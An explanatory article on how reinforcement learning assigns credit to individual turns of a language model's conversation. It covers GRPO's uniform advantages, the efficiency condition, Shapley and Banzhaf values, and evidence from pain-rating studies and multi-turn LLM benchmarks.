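# Should credit for a conversation's outcome add up across its turns?

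## What does it mean for credit to add up across a conversation's turns?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, a person or another program rates the result, and the training procedure makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to imitate text. They increasingly use it on whole conversations and long tasks involving tools, where the rating often comes only once, at the end. The credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky posed in 1961, is to work out which of the model's many actions led to that rating. Many training methods give each action a share of the final score, and the shares have to sum to the total.

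*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard setting, in which an agent makes decisions in an environment and may receive a reward after each one. The sum of these rewards is the return. The agent has to learn a rule of behaviour, called a policy, that maximizes the expected return. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model, seen as a rule for choosing the next message given the conversation so far.

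A turn is one message or action by the agent, together with the reply or observation that follows it. A trajectory is the full record from the first turn to the last. The outcome is a single score for the whole trajectory, such as a customer's rating, or 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. When the outcome is the only feedback, every reward before the last is zero and the return equals the outcome. Often nobody is available to give a score, so developers use a reward model, a second model they have trained to predict the score.

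Suppose an agent that handles support requests can ask the customer a clarifying question and can give an answer. The customer's problem gets solved with probability 0.2 if the agent does neither (some people fix things themselves), 0.2 if it only asks, 0.5 if it only answers, and 0.9 if it asks and then answers. These numbers are invented, but the set-up is realistic. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, trained an agent of almost the same form, which could search Wikipedia at most once and then had to answer.

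### One score for every turn

The simplest thing to do with a final score is to give it to every turn. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does roughly this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems, and Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCAP*, call it the recent de facto method for long agent tasks. For a given task the model produces a group of G complete attempts, and attempt i gets the score $R_i$. GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

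$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The result is the attempt's advantage, which is positive if the attempt beat the others in its group and negative if it did worse. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the better attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the worse ones. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.62 and each failure about -0.54. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 2.47. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, as a side effect, the division makes advantages larger when nearly all attempts at a question succeed or nearly all fail. Some versions leave the division out, as *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for tasks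 with a pass-or-fail score.

Every turn in a conversation gets the same $A_i$. Suppose the support agent always answers but asks its question only half of the time. Conversations succeed nine times in ten with the question and half of the time without it, so the average outcome is 0.7. Without the division, every solved conversation has an advantage of 0.3 and every unsolved one has -0.7. Asking therefore gets 0.2 on average, and skipping the question gets -0.2. These averages correctly favor asking, but individual conversations can reward skipping or penalize asking. Half of the conversations without the question still end well, and skipping gets 0.3 in those. One in ten conversations fails even though the agent both asked and answered, and asking gets -0.7 there. The difference between asking and skipping becomes clear only over many conversations.

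Zhong and colleagues make the same complaint in general terms, that uniform credit rewards harmful turns in successful attempts and penalises useful turns in failed ones. They also point out that when every attempt in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero, so the outcome supplies no signal. Once the support agent has learned to ask and answer every time, it will solve all eight conversations in a group about 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power), and it will learn nothing from those groups.

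The problem gets worse as conversations get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. One wrong tool call at turn 3 can make such a run fail, and dozens of sensible later actions then receive the same penalty. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail score, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly a hundred times worse than in a single-turn task. This is a rough estimate based on how variance grows with the number of turns, but few people in the field would dispute that the ratio worsens with length. *ProAS* (2026) calls the problem the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment", and *PBSD* (2026) describes the final outcome as a weak and noisy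 signal for the individual turns of a search agent.

### Credit, and the requirement that it sums

The obvious remedy is to give different turns different amounts of credit, where credit is the part of an outcome that a training method assigns to one turn. Neither this definition nor the field settles how to calculate that amount. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that many papers use the word without defining it formally, and they propose to treat credit as a measure of how much an action influenced an outcome. In their example, a small maze, the first move alone decides whether the agent reaches the reward. After a correct first move, every later move is optimal but none affects the outcome, so a good measure of credit has to separate the first move from the rest. Zhang warns that measuring influence requires comparing the action with some alternative and letting some policy finish the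 conversation. Each choice of alternative and policy defines a different quantity, so two papers can use "credit" for different quantities.

Efficiency is a condition on all the credits of a trajectory taken together. Write $c_t$ for the credit of turn t in a conversation of T turns, R for the outcome and b for a baseline. Then efficiency requires

$$c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_T = R - b$$

The term "efficiency" comes from game theory, where it means that the players divide everything they earned together. It doesn't refer to speed or cost.

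The baseline is the score to expect without the agent's turns, which for the support agent is 0.2. A solved conversation therefore has 1 - 0.2 = 0.8 to divide among its turns, and an unsolved one has 0 - 0.2 = -0.2. When the agent both asks and answers, the average amount is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (-0.2) = 0.7, which is just 0.9 minus 0.2. It is usually easier to work with such averages directly. Let the coalition value v(S) be the expected outcome when only the turns in the set S are present, let N be the set of all the turns, and let ∅ be the empty set. Averaged in this way, efficiency becomes

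$$c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_T = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) states the condition in this form. Many texts, including Hart (1990) in *Advances in Value Theory*, drop the last term because they assume that an empty group is worth nothing. This assumption is mathematically harmless because subtracting the same constant from every v(S) does not change what any member adds to any group, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) explains.

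The choice of baseline, though, can change who gets the credit. Feature attribution, a related field that divides a model's prediction among its inputs, has the same problem. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every additive method in that field needs a baseline. They take a function that multiplies two inputs and evaluate it where both equal 1, so the prediction is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), a standard attribution method gives each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the same method gives all the credit to the second input, because the first hasn't changed. The total to divide is 1 in both cases. Similarly, for a support agent, "neither turn" could mean silence, a generic holding message or a referral to the help page, and the customer's chances may differ under each.

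Many useful ways of assigning credit do not satisfy efficiency. GRPO assigns the whole advantage to each turn, so in a run of 64 turns the credits sum to 64 times the advantage. (The usual GRPO objective averages over the tokens in an attempt, which shrinks the overall update but doesn't change how turns compare with one another.) Zhong and colleagues' method does not divide the outcome either. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to remove a song from every playlist, and the agent deletes it from one but forgets a second that it had already seen. The method scores this single turn +0.5 for progress and -0.6 for misusing known information, then adjusts the result and adds it to GRPO's advantage. The scores come from a fixed table, and their sum over a run need not match the outcome. An old idea in economics is to pay each person what the group would lose without them, but Hart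 notes that these payments generally do not sum to what the group earned.

Other methods require the turns' credits to add up to the outcome, a property called efficiency. The Shapley value, which averages what a turn adds over every possible order of the turns, satisfies it exactly. Return decomposition aims for it by learning per-turn rewards whose sum predicts the outcome.

### Two other meanings of "additive"

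The literature also uses the word "additive" for two properties that are easily confused with efficiency. One is that a return is a sum of rewards, which is true by definition and doesn't involve dividing a total. Zeng and colleagues give their search agent 0.2 for a valid tool call and another 0.5 if the correct answer appears in the search results. The final answer earns separate rewards, including 1.0 if it matches the correct one exactly. An agent that earns both search rewards and then answers wrongly still gets 0.7 for its first turn. Here the designers chose the individual rewards and the total follows from them, whereas efficiency starts from a total they didn't choose, such as the customer's rating or the success of the task, and requires the parts to add up to it.

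The other is an axiom about the Shapley value, and its name is additivity. Suppose a company scores each conversation twice, once for solving the problem and once for politeness, and then adds the two scores. Additivity means that a turn's credit for the combined score equals its credit for the first score plus its credit for the second. In symbols, if v and w are two ways of valuing the same turns,

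$$c_t(v + w) = c_t(v) + c_t(w)$$

Additivity concerns the sum of one turn's credit across several scores, while efficiency concerns the sum of all turns' credit for one score. A rule can have either property without the other. Crediting each turn with the amount the conversation's score would drop without it satisfies additivity but usually not efficiency. Giving the entire total to whichever turn does the most on its own satisfies efficiency but not additivity, because a different turn may do the most once the scores are combined. *SHAP-XRT* (2022) uses "Additivity" for the requirement that the shares sum to the total, which is called efficiency here, and calls the other axiom "Linearity".

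### The part that two turns produce together

Efficiency would be easy to satisfy if each turn contributed a fixed amount whatever else happened in the conversation. The support agent's turns do not behave like that. Asking the question and stopping there leaves the customer's chances at 0.2, so by itself the question adds nothing. Answering without asking raises them from 0.2 to 0.5, so by itself the answer adds 0.3. Together the two turns add 0.7. The missing 0.4 is the interaction, the part of the outcome that the turns produce jointly, beyond the sum of their separate effects:

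$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{question}) - v(\text{answer}) + v(\varnothing) = 0.9 - 0.2 - 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.4$$

One could argue that the 0.4 should go to the answer, since a question that nobody follows up is worthless, or to the question, since without it the answer works only half the time. Both arguments rest on true statements about the same four numbers. The efficiency equation requires only that the two turns' credits add up to 0.4, so it allows giving all of it to either turn or splitting it between them. The choice matters because credit determines which turns training makes more frequent.

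Turns like these, which are worth more together than apart, are complements, while turns that are worth less together are substitutes. Suppose a customer needs one piece of information, and the agent can either send a link to it or type it out. Either message is certain to solve the problem, so sending both adds nothing. Turns can also clash. Suppose the agent knows two fixes, each of which works 80% of the time on its own, but the second undoes the first. A customer who follows both is back to a 20% chance of solving the problem.

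| Turns present | Question and answer | Substitutes | Clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| First only | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total to divide | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0.4 | -1 | -1.2 |

In the substitutes example, each turn is worth 1 by itself, but the credits for both must sum to 1. The clash example is odder because the credits must sum to zero, as if the agent had done nothing. Yet either message alone would have raised the customer's chances from 0.2 to 0.8, and so would deleting either one from the finished conversation.

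## Is a conversation's outcome a sum of what its turns are worth?

A training method can impose efficiency on any outcome, even that of the two clashing fixes. Whether the outcome itself behaves like a sum is a separate question, and experiments can answer it. An outcome is additive if every turn t has a fixed worth $w_t$ that does not depend on the rest of the conversation, so that for every set S of turns

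$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{t \in S} w_t$$

If a conversation's outcome were the sum of what each turn $t$ is worth, $w_t$, a training method could credit each turn with $w_t$, and moving a turn earlier or later would make no difference.

The evidence on people's ratings is older than the evidence on task success, and most of it is about pain.

### How people rate a whole experience

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15 °C, which is still unpleasant but noticeably less so for most people. The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 picked the longer one. It contained all the pain of the short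 trial plus another half minute, so anyone trying to minimize total pain would have picked the short one. In a rerun where students did not report their discomfort from moment to moment, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial.

Kahneman and colleagues favor the explanation now known as the peak-end rule. People judge an episode by something like the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and mostly ignore how long it lasted. In an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, people read records of someone else's discomfort, noted every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less bad than 2-5-8. Summing the ratings gives 19 and 15, which would make the longer series worse. The averages of peak and end are 6 and 8, which matches people's judgments. By this measure, the final 4 improves the episode by two points. Adding a 4 to the series 2-3 would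 instead make the episode worse, because the average of peak and end would rise from 3 to 4. Under this rule a moment has no fixed worth, and whether it makes the episode better or worse depends on what came before.

The effect also shows up outside the laboratory. In the randomized trial *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), doctors prolonged the procedure for half of the 682 patients by briefly leaving the tip of the instrument in place at the end. Those patients ranked the procedure as less unpleasant than the others did (4.1 against 4.6, where 8 was the worst) and were slightly more likely to return for another in the following years. The meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) found that the peak-end effect was large and robust, and stronger than the effect of an episode's duration or its beginning.

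The peak and the end don't fully explain what people remember, however. For a mentally demanding task, *Mental effort and discomfort* found that the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict how much effort people remembered, while the total did not. In its review of the peak-end rule's limits, *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reports that the influence of the peak and the end weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. It also reports that for ordinary days, the average feeling over the day is the best predictor, and people largely ignore endings.

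An average is proportional to the sum only if all conversations have the same number of turns. If customers rate by the average, adding a pleasant but unremarkable turn to an excellent conversation lowers its rating. Customers usually rate a support chat within minutes, which favors the peak-end rule, but a chat about a refund is closer in intensity to an ordinary day than to the pain of ice water, which favors the average. Both inferences are extrapolations, since nobody in these experiments rated the turns of a conversation.

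### Tasks that arrive in pieces

When a program can check a task, scoring doesn't depend on human memory. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces, for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one further fact per message. The model can reply in any way. The program checks every answer the model gives, and the conversation succeeds as soon as one is right.

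Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores fell by 39% on average when models received an instruction in pieces over several turns instead of all at once. Models that received all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message kept 95% of their original score, so splitting up the instruction explains little of the drop by itself. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. When the same model was given the same instruction ten times, its better and worse runs ended about 50 points apart on a 100-point scale.

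Laban and colleagues think that models guess too early and then rely too heavily on the guess. Code and mathematics conversations averaged 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and harder instructions might lead to earlier guesses. Still, the conversations with early guesses scored worse despite including more attempts at the answer.

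In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the simulated user ended the conversation by restating every fact in a single message, and the model got one last try. GPT-4o scored 76.6 this way, up from 59.1 without the restatement, but it scored 90.9 when the same list of facts was the first and only message. The last message contained everything the model needed, so the 14-point shortfall must come from the earlier messages.

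Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported an average loss of 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, made the simulated user less patient. Over seven messages it added details twice, corrected itself twice and switched to a related task twice. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics. On software engineering it fell only from 86% to 80%, and DeepSeek V3.2 did not fall at all. (Three models dropped to zero there, but GPT 5.1 at least was running out of its allowance of tool calls, which is a different problem.)

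The size of the loss can change even when the task stays the same. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reduced it by having a go-between rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) removed most of the loss for facts that arrive late by training models on their own single-message behavior. A hasty guess at turn 2 does much more harm if the model sticks to it in later turns. Training can change whether the model does so, and the credit the guess deserves therefore changes during training.

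### Editing one message at a time

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than it did with the full instruction. They replaced one of the model's earlier messages with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages as recorded, and let the model write new replies. They repeated this for each earlier message in turn. In 76 of the 157 conversations with a pass-or-fail score, replacing just one message was enough to turn failure into success.

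Their counts also allow a direct test of additivity. In 151 of the 237 conversations at least one replacement helped, and in 100 of these more than one did. Of the 151, 76 were pass-or-fail and 75 had graded scores, so at least 25 of the 100 were pass-or-fail. In each of those 25, replacing either of two messages alone took the score from 0 to 1. If the outcome were a sum, replacing both would give a score of 2, which is impossible on a pass-or-fail task. The two messages behave like the clashing fixes, where removing either one is enough.

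Some of these reversals will be luck. Li and colleagues reran 60 of the most dramatic replacements with the models' randomness set to the minimum, and only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. They also replayed 40 conversations from one model, Qwen3-14B, with and without the edit. Of 219 replacements, 57 beat the unedited replay, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference. The average gain was 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a real effect but much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

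### Sums with a memory

Most work on learning rewards from human judgments has assumed additivity anyway. The rater supposedly gives each step a score on its own and adds up the scores. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, dropped the first half of this assumption and kept the second. Multiple instance learning is the problem of learning about single items when only whole bags of them have labels. Here the bag is a trajectory, its label is the total score, and the items are the steps. Early and colleagues write the total as

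$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step t, $a_t$ is the action, and $h_t$ is a memory that the rule δ updates after every step. The learning program sees the trajectories and their totals, and has to work out R, δ and the starting memory. For this Early and colleagues used LSTMs, neural networks that carry a memory from one step to the next.

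Early and colleagues tested their models on five simulated tasks. In one, an agent earns reward for time spent in a treasure zone, but only after picking up a key in another zone. The recorded state includes the agent's position but not whether it has the key. A model that scored each step independently predicted the total reward with a mean squared error of 7.76, while the three models with memory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. In a plot of the best design's memory, the states with and without the key formed separate groups. The other tasks involved a treasure that is harmful until halfway through, a treasure that moves, a charging station, and a lunar lander that has to take off again. Agents trained on rewards from the best design performed nearly as well as agents given the true rewards and hidden information, and did better on two tasks.

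All the labels came from programmed rules, so these experiments show that a model can recover such dependencies when they exist, but not that human raters have them. Encouragingly, though, at least 30% of the labels had to be scrambled before the best memory model did as badly as the memoryless model did with clean labels.

G is still a sum. Once a step's reward may depend on everything before it, any outcome can be written as a sum, because the whole amount can go on the last step. In the key task, all the reward falls on the steps in the treasure zone, and picking up the key earns nothing. The support agent's rewards could follow the same pattern, with 0 for the question and 0.7 for the answer that uses it. These rewards add up to the correct total, but an agent that looked only at the reward for its current turn would never learn to ask.

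A correct total also doesn't guarantee a sensible division among the steps. One of the memory models predicted the total so far after each step and took the increase as that step's reward. On the key task, it had the smallest error for totals, but its error for single steps was 0.010, barely better than the memoryless model's 0.011 and much worse than the best model's 0.001.

### What a rater might be adding up

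A rater who compares two excerpts could be adding up something other than rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, start from the usual model of such comparisons, in which the probability of preferring excerpt 1 depends on the difference between the two sums of rewards:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{1} r - \sum_{2} r\Big)$$

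They call the sum of rewards within an excerpt its partial return. Now suppose that a delivery van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination. In one excerpt it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both partial returns are -2, so the usual model predicts a coin flip, although most people would surely prefer the first. Knox and colleagues replace the partial return with regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available:

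$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the expected return if the agent plays perfectly from situation $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a_t$ and then plays perfectly. The van that approaches its destination has a regret of 0. The other van has a regret of 4, because each wrong step loses one point and undoing it loses another.

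Fifty people who had learned the rules of a delivery game gave 1,812 preferences between short excerpts of play. Knox and colleagues measured how badly two models, partial return and regret, predicted these preferences, on a scale where guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. Both models leave most of the variation unexplained, but regret improves on guessing by nearly twice as much as partial return does.

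This does not count against adding up, because regret is itself a sum. If two complete conversations start in the same way and chance plays no part in them, the two models make identical predictions. Their predictions can differ when somebody judges an excerpt or a single turn. Suppose a rater sees the support agent answer without asking its question first. That turn raised the customer's chances from 0.2 to 0.5, which looks like a contribution of 0.3. But the best available turn would have raised them to 0.9, so the agent's turn was a mistake with a regret of 0.4, despite its positive credit. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a practical problem: many developers fit the partial-return model to preferences that people may have formed by regret. They then treat the result as a reward, when it actually measures how good each choice was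 compared with the best alternative.

### Four ways for the sum to fail

The pattern with the best evidence in conversations is that one turn spoils the rest. Laban and colleagues' restatement test and Li and colleagues' replacements both changed conversations and observed the effect, which is stronger evidence than comparing conversations that happened to differ. Li and colleagues also replaced all of a model's earlier messages at once, which rescued 303 of 595 failed conversations. Scoring a mathematical solution by its worst step likewise assumes that one step can spoil the rest.

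It also broke 195 of 1,329 successful ones, and on average it made code worse. Presumably the final program often builds on earlier drafts, which would make those turns complements. The user's facts are complements almost by definition, since nobody can solve the problem about Jay's snowballs without the melting rate. The evidence is weaker for the clarifying question, which is the most important example here. Laban and colleagues found that results were better when models clarified or discussed the problem before answering, but this is only a correlation. Their simulated user also keeps revealing facts whether or not the model asks, so their set-up probably understates the value of a good question.

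Order effects are well documented for tasks. A user who says "New York" and then "Brooklyn" wants something different from one who says them in reverse, and *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that models keep treating withdrawn requests as active. Laban and colleagues found that when models summarized documents that arrived over eight turns, 20% of the citations in the last summary went to documents from the final turn and only 8% to those from the second. But later turns do not consistently count more. In Li and colleagues' data, a message's distance from the end had almost no correlation with the effect of replacing it (-0.005). For ratings, the idea that the ending carries special weight is extrapolated from studies of ice water and colonoscopies.

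Support is weakest for the idea that turns can substitute for each other. The closest evidence is again about pain, where ratings of procedures lasting 4 to 69 minutes did not depend on their length, as if further minutes of the same thing added nothing. A second apology may well add nothing either, but this is a guess. In conversations, even literal repetition can help. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 65.3 when the simulated user repeated all the earlier facts in every message. Li and colleagues did find that 57.6% of their single replacements changed nothing, but the replaced message may have been irrelevant, or another message may have had the same effect, good or bad. Telling these cases apart would require replacing two messages at once.

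## How does the Shapley value divide an outcome between turns that depend on each other?

Because turns interact, dividing an outcome between them requires a rule for the part that several turns produce together. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide earnings among players who cooperate. In a conversation, the players are the turns and the earnings are the outcome.

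To compute Shapley values, we add the turns to an empty conversation one at a time and credit each turn with the change in the expected outcome when we add it. A turn's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The support agent has two turns, so there are two orders. If we add the question first, the customer's chances stay at 0.2, and the answer then raises them to 0.9, so the question gets 0 and the answer gets 0.7. If we add the answer first, it raises the chances from 0.2 to 0.5, and the question then raises them to 0.9, so the answer gets 0.3 and the question gets 0.4. The averages are 0.2 for the question and 0.5 for the answer, which add up to the required 0.7.

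For a conversation of T turns, the Shapley value of turn t is

$$c_t = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{t\}} \frac{|S|!\,(T-|S|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{t\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The difference in brackets is the turn's marginal contribution to S, which is what it adds when exactly the turns in S are already there. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly those turns come before it. With three turns, a given turn joins first in a third of the orders and last in another third. The sum runs over every set of other turns. A run of 64 turns has about nine billion billion such sets, so in practice people estimate the sum from a random sample of orders.

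### Four axioms leave one rule

The Shapley value is popular largely because Shapley proved that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions at once. Efficiency requires the credits to sum to the total being divided. Symmetry requires equal credit for two turns that always add the same amount, whichever other turns are present. The null-player axiom requires zero credit for a turn that never adds anything to any set. Linearity requires a turn's credit for the sum of two scores to equal the sum of its credits for each, and requires the credits to double when a score doubles.

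The proof also shows how the Shapley value divides the credit for an interaction. Take an all-or-nothing task, which succeeds if every turn in some set A is present and fails otherwise. Turns outside A never make a difference, so they get zero. Turns inside A are interchangeable, so they share the total of 1 equally and get 1/|A| each. Three axioms are enough to determine all these credits. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) explains that any coalition value is a weighted sum of such tasks. Linearity therefore extends the result to every other case.

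The weights in that sum are known as Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi:

$$d(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A|-|B|}\, v(B)$$

The dividend of a single turn is what it adds by itself. The dividend of a pair is its interaction, and the dividend of a larger group is whatever remains after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. The Shapley value shares each dividend equally among the members of its group:

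$$c_t = \sum_{A \ni t} \frac{d(A)}{|A|}$$

In the support example, the question has a dividend of 0, the answer has 0.3, and the pair has 0.4. Each turn gets half of the pair's 0.4, which again gives 0.2 for the question and 0.5 for the answer.

This equal split is a convention. Even after an experimenter has measured all four of the customer's chances precisely, no further observation could show that 0.2 each is correct and 0.1 against 0.3 is wrong. The equal split comes from using linearity to separate an all-or-nothing task from the rest, then applying symmetry and efficiency to that task.

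*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes two large families of rules that keep the total. In one, the user chooses how to split each dividend among its members, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. In the other, the user chooses how likely each order is. Any such choice keeps the total, because along a single order each turn starts from the value where the previous one stopped, so the changes sum to the final value minus the initial value. If the question joins first with probability p, it gets 0.4(1 - p) and the answer gets 0.3 + 0.4p. The question's credit can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.4 without changing the total, and p = 1/2 gives the Shapley value.

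The Shapley value treats all orders of the players as equally likely, which is natural when the players have no order. But turns happen in sequence, and whether credit should respect that sequence depends on what "a conversation without this turn" means, which is a separate problem.

*It Pays to Brag?* (2026), a paper on rules for fair credit, calls the efficiency and null-player axioms very natural but finds linearity harder to defend, because the scores being added may depend on each other. For example, a company might score a conversation once for solving the problem and again for the customer's thanks, although customers mostly say thanks when their problem is solved. The paper instead proposes a weaker condition of diminishing returns, so that overlapping contributions don't earn extra credit when considered together. But dropping linearity doesn't necessarily avoid the equal split,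 because efficiency and symmetry still lead to the Shapley value if a turn's credit depends only on its own marginal contributions.

### The same conversations under other rules

Three simpler rules need no averaging. Stand-alone credit is the value a turn adds to an empty conversation. Leave-one-out credit is the value the finished conversation would lose without the turn. The third rule follows the order in which the agent actually spoke and credits each turn with the change it makes at that point. This rule takes the value of the question alone to be the value of a conversation in which the agent asks it and then stops. The table applies these rules and the Shapley value to the support agent, to the two messages that each solve the problem alone, and to the two fixes that undo each other.

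| Rule | Question, answer | Sum | Substitutes | Sum | Clash | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.4, 0.7 | 1.1 | 0, 0 | 0 | -0.6, -0.6 | -1.2 |
| Shapley | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Order spoken | 0, 0.7 | 0.7 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.6, -0.6 | 0 |

The sums differ because the rules count the interaction a different number of times. Stand-alone credit leaves it out. Leave-one-out credit counts it twice, giving the full 0.4 to the question and again to the answer. In a task that fails unless all ten turns are present, every turn has a leave-one-out credit of 1 and the sum is 10. An efficient rule counts each interaction exactly once, and the order-spoken rule does so by giving all of it to the last turn in the group.

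The leave-one-out figures can still be correct, because each describes the effect of a single edit. Deleting the question from the finished conversation lowers the customer's outcome by 0.4, and deleting the answer lowers it by 0.7, even though deleting both cannot lower it by 1.1.

Leave-one-out credit is easiest to misread when turns are substitutes, like the link and the typed-out information. Deleting just one of them changes nothing, so both get zero credit, even though nothing else solved the customer's problem. A developer who removed both messages because of those zeros would lower the success rate from 1 to 0. The same problem occurs in regression. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) recommend a version of leave-one-out for measuring how much an input matters to a prediction, but they acknowledge that an input with a perfect duplicate scores zero and that users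 may wrongly conclude it is irrelevant. The Shapley value partly fixes this by sharing the credit among the duplicates, but with ten copies each gets only a tenth, which can also look like very little.

For the clashing fixes, the Shapley value is the misleading one, because it gives both turns zero even though either fix alone would have helped. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues give a more serious example with the same structure in *Shapley Residuals*. An invented admissions rule scores applicants by gender g and department d, each coded as 1 or -1, as g + d - 2gd, and admits those with a positive score. A woman applying to the first department has g = 1 and d = 1, so she scores 0 and is rejected. A man with the same application would score 2 and get in. Yet the Shapley values of her gender and her department are both zero, because each raises her score on its own and lowers it by the same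 amount when added to the other.

### What giving up the total makes possible

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* places the Shapley value in a wider family, in which a turn's credit is some weighted average of its marginal contributions. All members of the family satisfy linearity and the null-player axiom, but in general they satisfy neither efficiency nor symmetry. The most familiar of the others is the Banzhaf value, which gives every set of other turns the same weight:

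$$b_t = \frac{1}{2^{T-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{t\}} \big[v(S \cup \{t\}) - v(S)\big]$$

With two turns, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value, so the support agent's credits are again 0.2 and 0.5. With three turns, the two values can differ. If a task needs all three turns, each turn makes a difference only when both others are present, which is one of the four possible sets of other turns, so each gets 1/4 and the credits sum to 3/4. If any two of the three turns are enough, each gets 1/2 and the credits sum to 3/2.

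The Banzhaf value replaces efficiency with a property called 2-efficiency, which *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) includes among its axioms. If two players merge into one, the merged player's credit equals the sum of what the two had separately. This matters for conversations because the boundaries between turns are partly arbitrary. Suppose the support agent sends its answer as two messages, each useless without the other. The customer's chances don't change, but the Shapley value now divides the 0.4 among three turns. The question's credit falls from 0.2 to 0.13, and the two halves of the answer get 0.28 each, or 0.57 together instead of 0.5. Under the Banzhaf value, the halves get 0.25 each and keep their combined 0.5. The question's credit still falls, to 0.1, because 2-efficiency preserves only the combined credit of turns that merge or split. The question's leave-one-out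 credit stays at 0.4 throughout, but each half of the answer now has 0.7.

#### Credit for pairs

Another possibility is to stop forcing the interaction into the credits of single turns and report it separately. Guillermo Owen defined an index for this purpose. For turns i and j it starts from the marginal interaction

$$\Delta_{ij}v(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

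and averages it over all sets S of the remaining turns. The result is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, recount that Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered Owen's index twenty years later. Grabisch then extended it to larger groups, and Grabisch and Roubens gave it its first set of axioms.

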